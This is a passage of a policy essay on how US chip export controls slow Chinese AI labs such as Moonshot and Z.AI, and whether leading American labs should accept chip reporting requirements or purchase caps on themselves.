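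If Moonshot's interval doubles, it will release half as many major models a year, a slowdown at the top of Suleyman's range. But he was estimating the effect of a weaker chip that companies could still buy in quantity, while Moonshot's figure is a forecast of the effect of losing a source of compute completely. If every Chinese lab slowed to half the frontier's pace, their average lag, which Epoch AI put at seven months, would grow by about six months a year.

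Some chips also get past the controls. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. If he is right, the controls failed to stop a determined company from building a strong model, although its willingness to break the rules suggests it had no good substitute for the chips.

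The American labs are slowing Chinese developers as well. Z.AI planned to release its model GLM-5.5 in November but missed that date, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, one of The Business Times' sources said. The new rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes pressure from Washington and the American labs, so it will be hard to tell how much of any later delay the chip rule caused.

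None of this slows the leading American labs, and it may even help them a little, because any capacity that Chinese companies can no longer rent becomes available to others. Stan reports that data centres across Asia are trying to sell American buyers the capacity they had meant for Chinese customers. The price of renting a B300 fell by 7 per cent in less than a month, to $7.19 an hour, though the fall may have other causes and the price is still well above the $4.55 of a year earlier.

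Existing controls therefore do not delay the first model with a dangerous capability. They may delay when such a capability becomes widely available, because Chinese labs often release models that anyone can download. They could also make an American slowdown easier by widening the lead over China. Amodei treats that lead as the limit on how far democracies can slow down. But a wider lead will provide more time only if the American labs use it to slow down.

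Mallaby would trade some of the controls for an agreement with China to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. He thinks Washington worries too much about staying ahead of China and too little about what happens when a Chinese lab releases a model as capable as Mythos for anyone to download. If China kept to it, such an agreement would address that danger more directly than a delay of some months.

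Using the choke point against China may eventually weaken the choke point itself. Nvidia argues that cutting off Chinese customers encourages China to build its own chips. Mallaby doesn't share that objection, but he was impressed by how self-sufficient Huawei has become, with its own chips, models and cloud service. China was investing in a domestic chip industry long before the export controls, so they would be only partly responsible for its success. But if China does succeed, a worldwide slowdown could no longer rely on ASML and TSMC, and would need Beijing's help at every stage of the supply chain.

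### Choke points for other people

The chip limits that lab leaders have asked for would mostly restrict their rivals. In 2023 Suleyman wanted every buyer of Nvidia's chips to accept commitments that Inflection had already made. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. He credited export controls with much of America's lead, and called two bills that would tighten them, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. The essay includes no limit on how many chips an American lab may buy. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic could keep expanding while the Chinese companies it accuses of copying Claude got fewer chips.

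Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about export controls, and each takes the side that suits its business. Nvidia gains from more customers, while Anthropic gains from fewer competitors for scarce chips. Either may still be right, and Amodei's fears about authoritarian governments give him another reason to treat Chinese buyers differently from American competitors.

Amodei answers the charge of self-interest by saying that he wants rules for Anthropic too. In the June essay, he calls for compulsory outside testing of every model above a compute threshold and for government power to block the release of a dangerous model. In November he also proposed speed limits, which would hurt the leading lab most, while still "holding the line on export controls".

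However, the controls on China are already in force, backed by licences and penalties, while the limits on American labs are still proposals. If Congress never passes them, Anthropic will have helped slow its Chinese rivals but not itself, whatever Amodei intended.

Labs could ask for the choke point to cover them as well. Barnett notes that slowing AI development would take largely the same machinery as stopping it, and the November rule created a small part of it by requiring reports on chips that American companies receive in five countries. A lab could ask Congress to extend those reports to every large buyer, including buyers in the United States. This would burden the lab very little, and a regulator would know where the chips were before anyone had to decide whether to limit them. Supporting a cap on its own chip purchases would be a much bigger sacrifice for a lab, and much better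 evidence that it wanted everyone to slow down.
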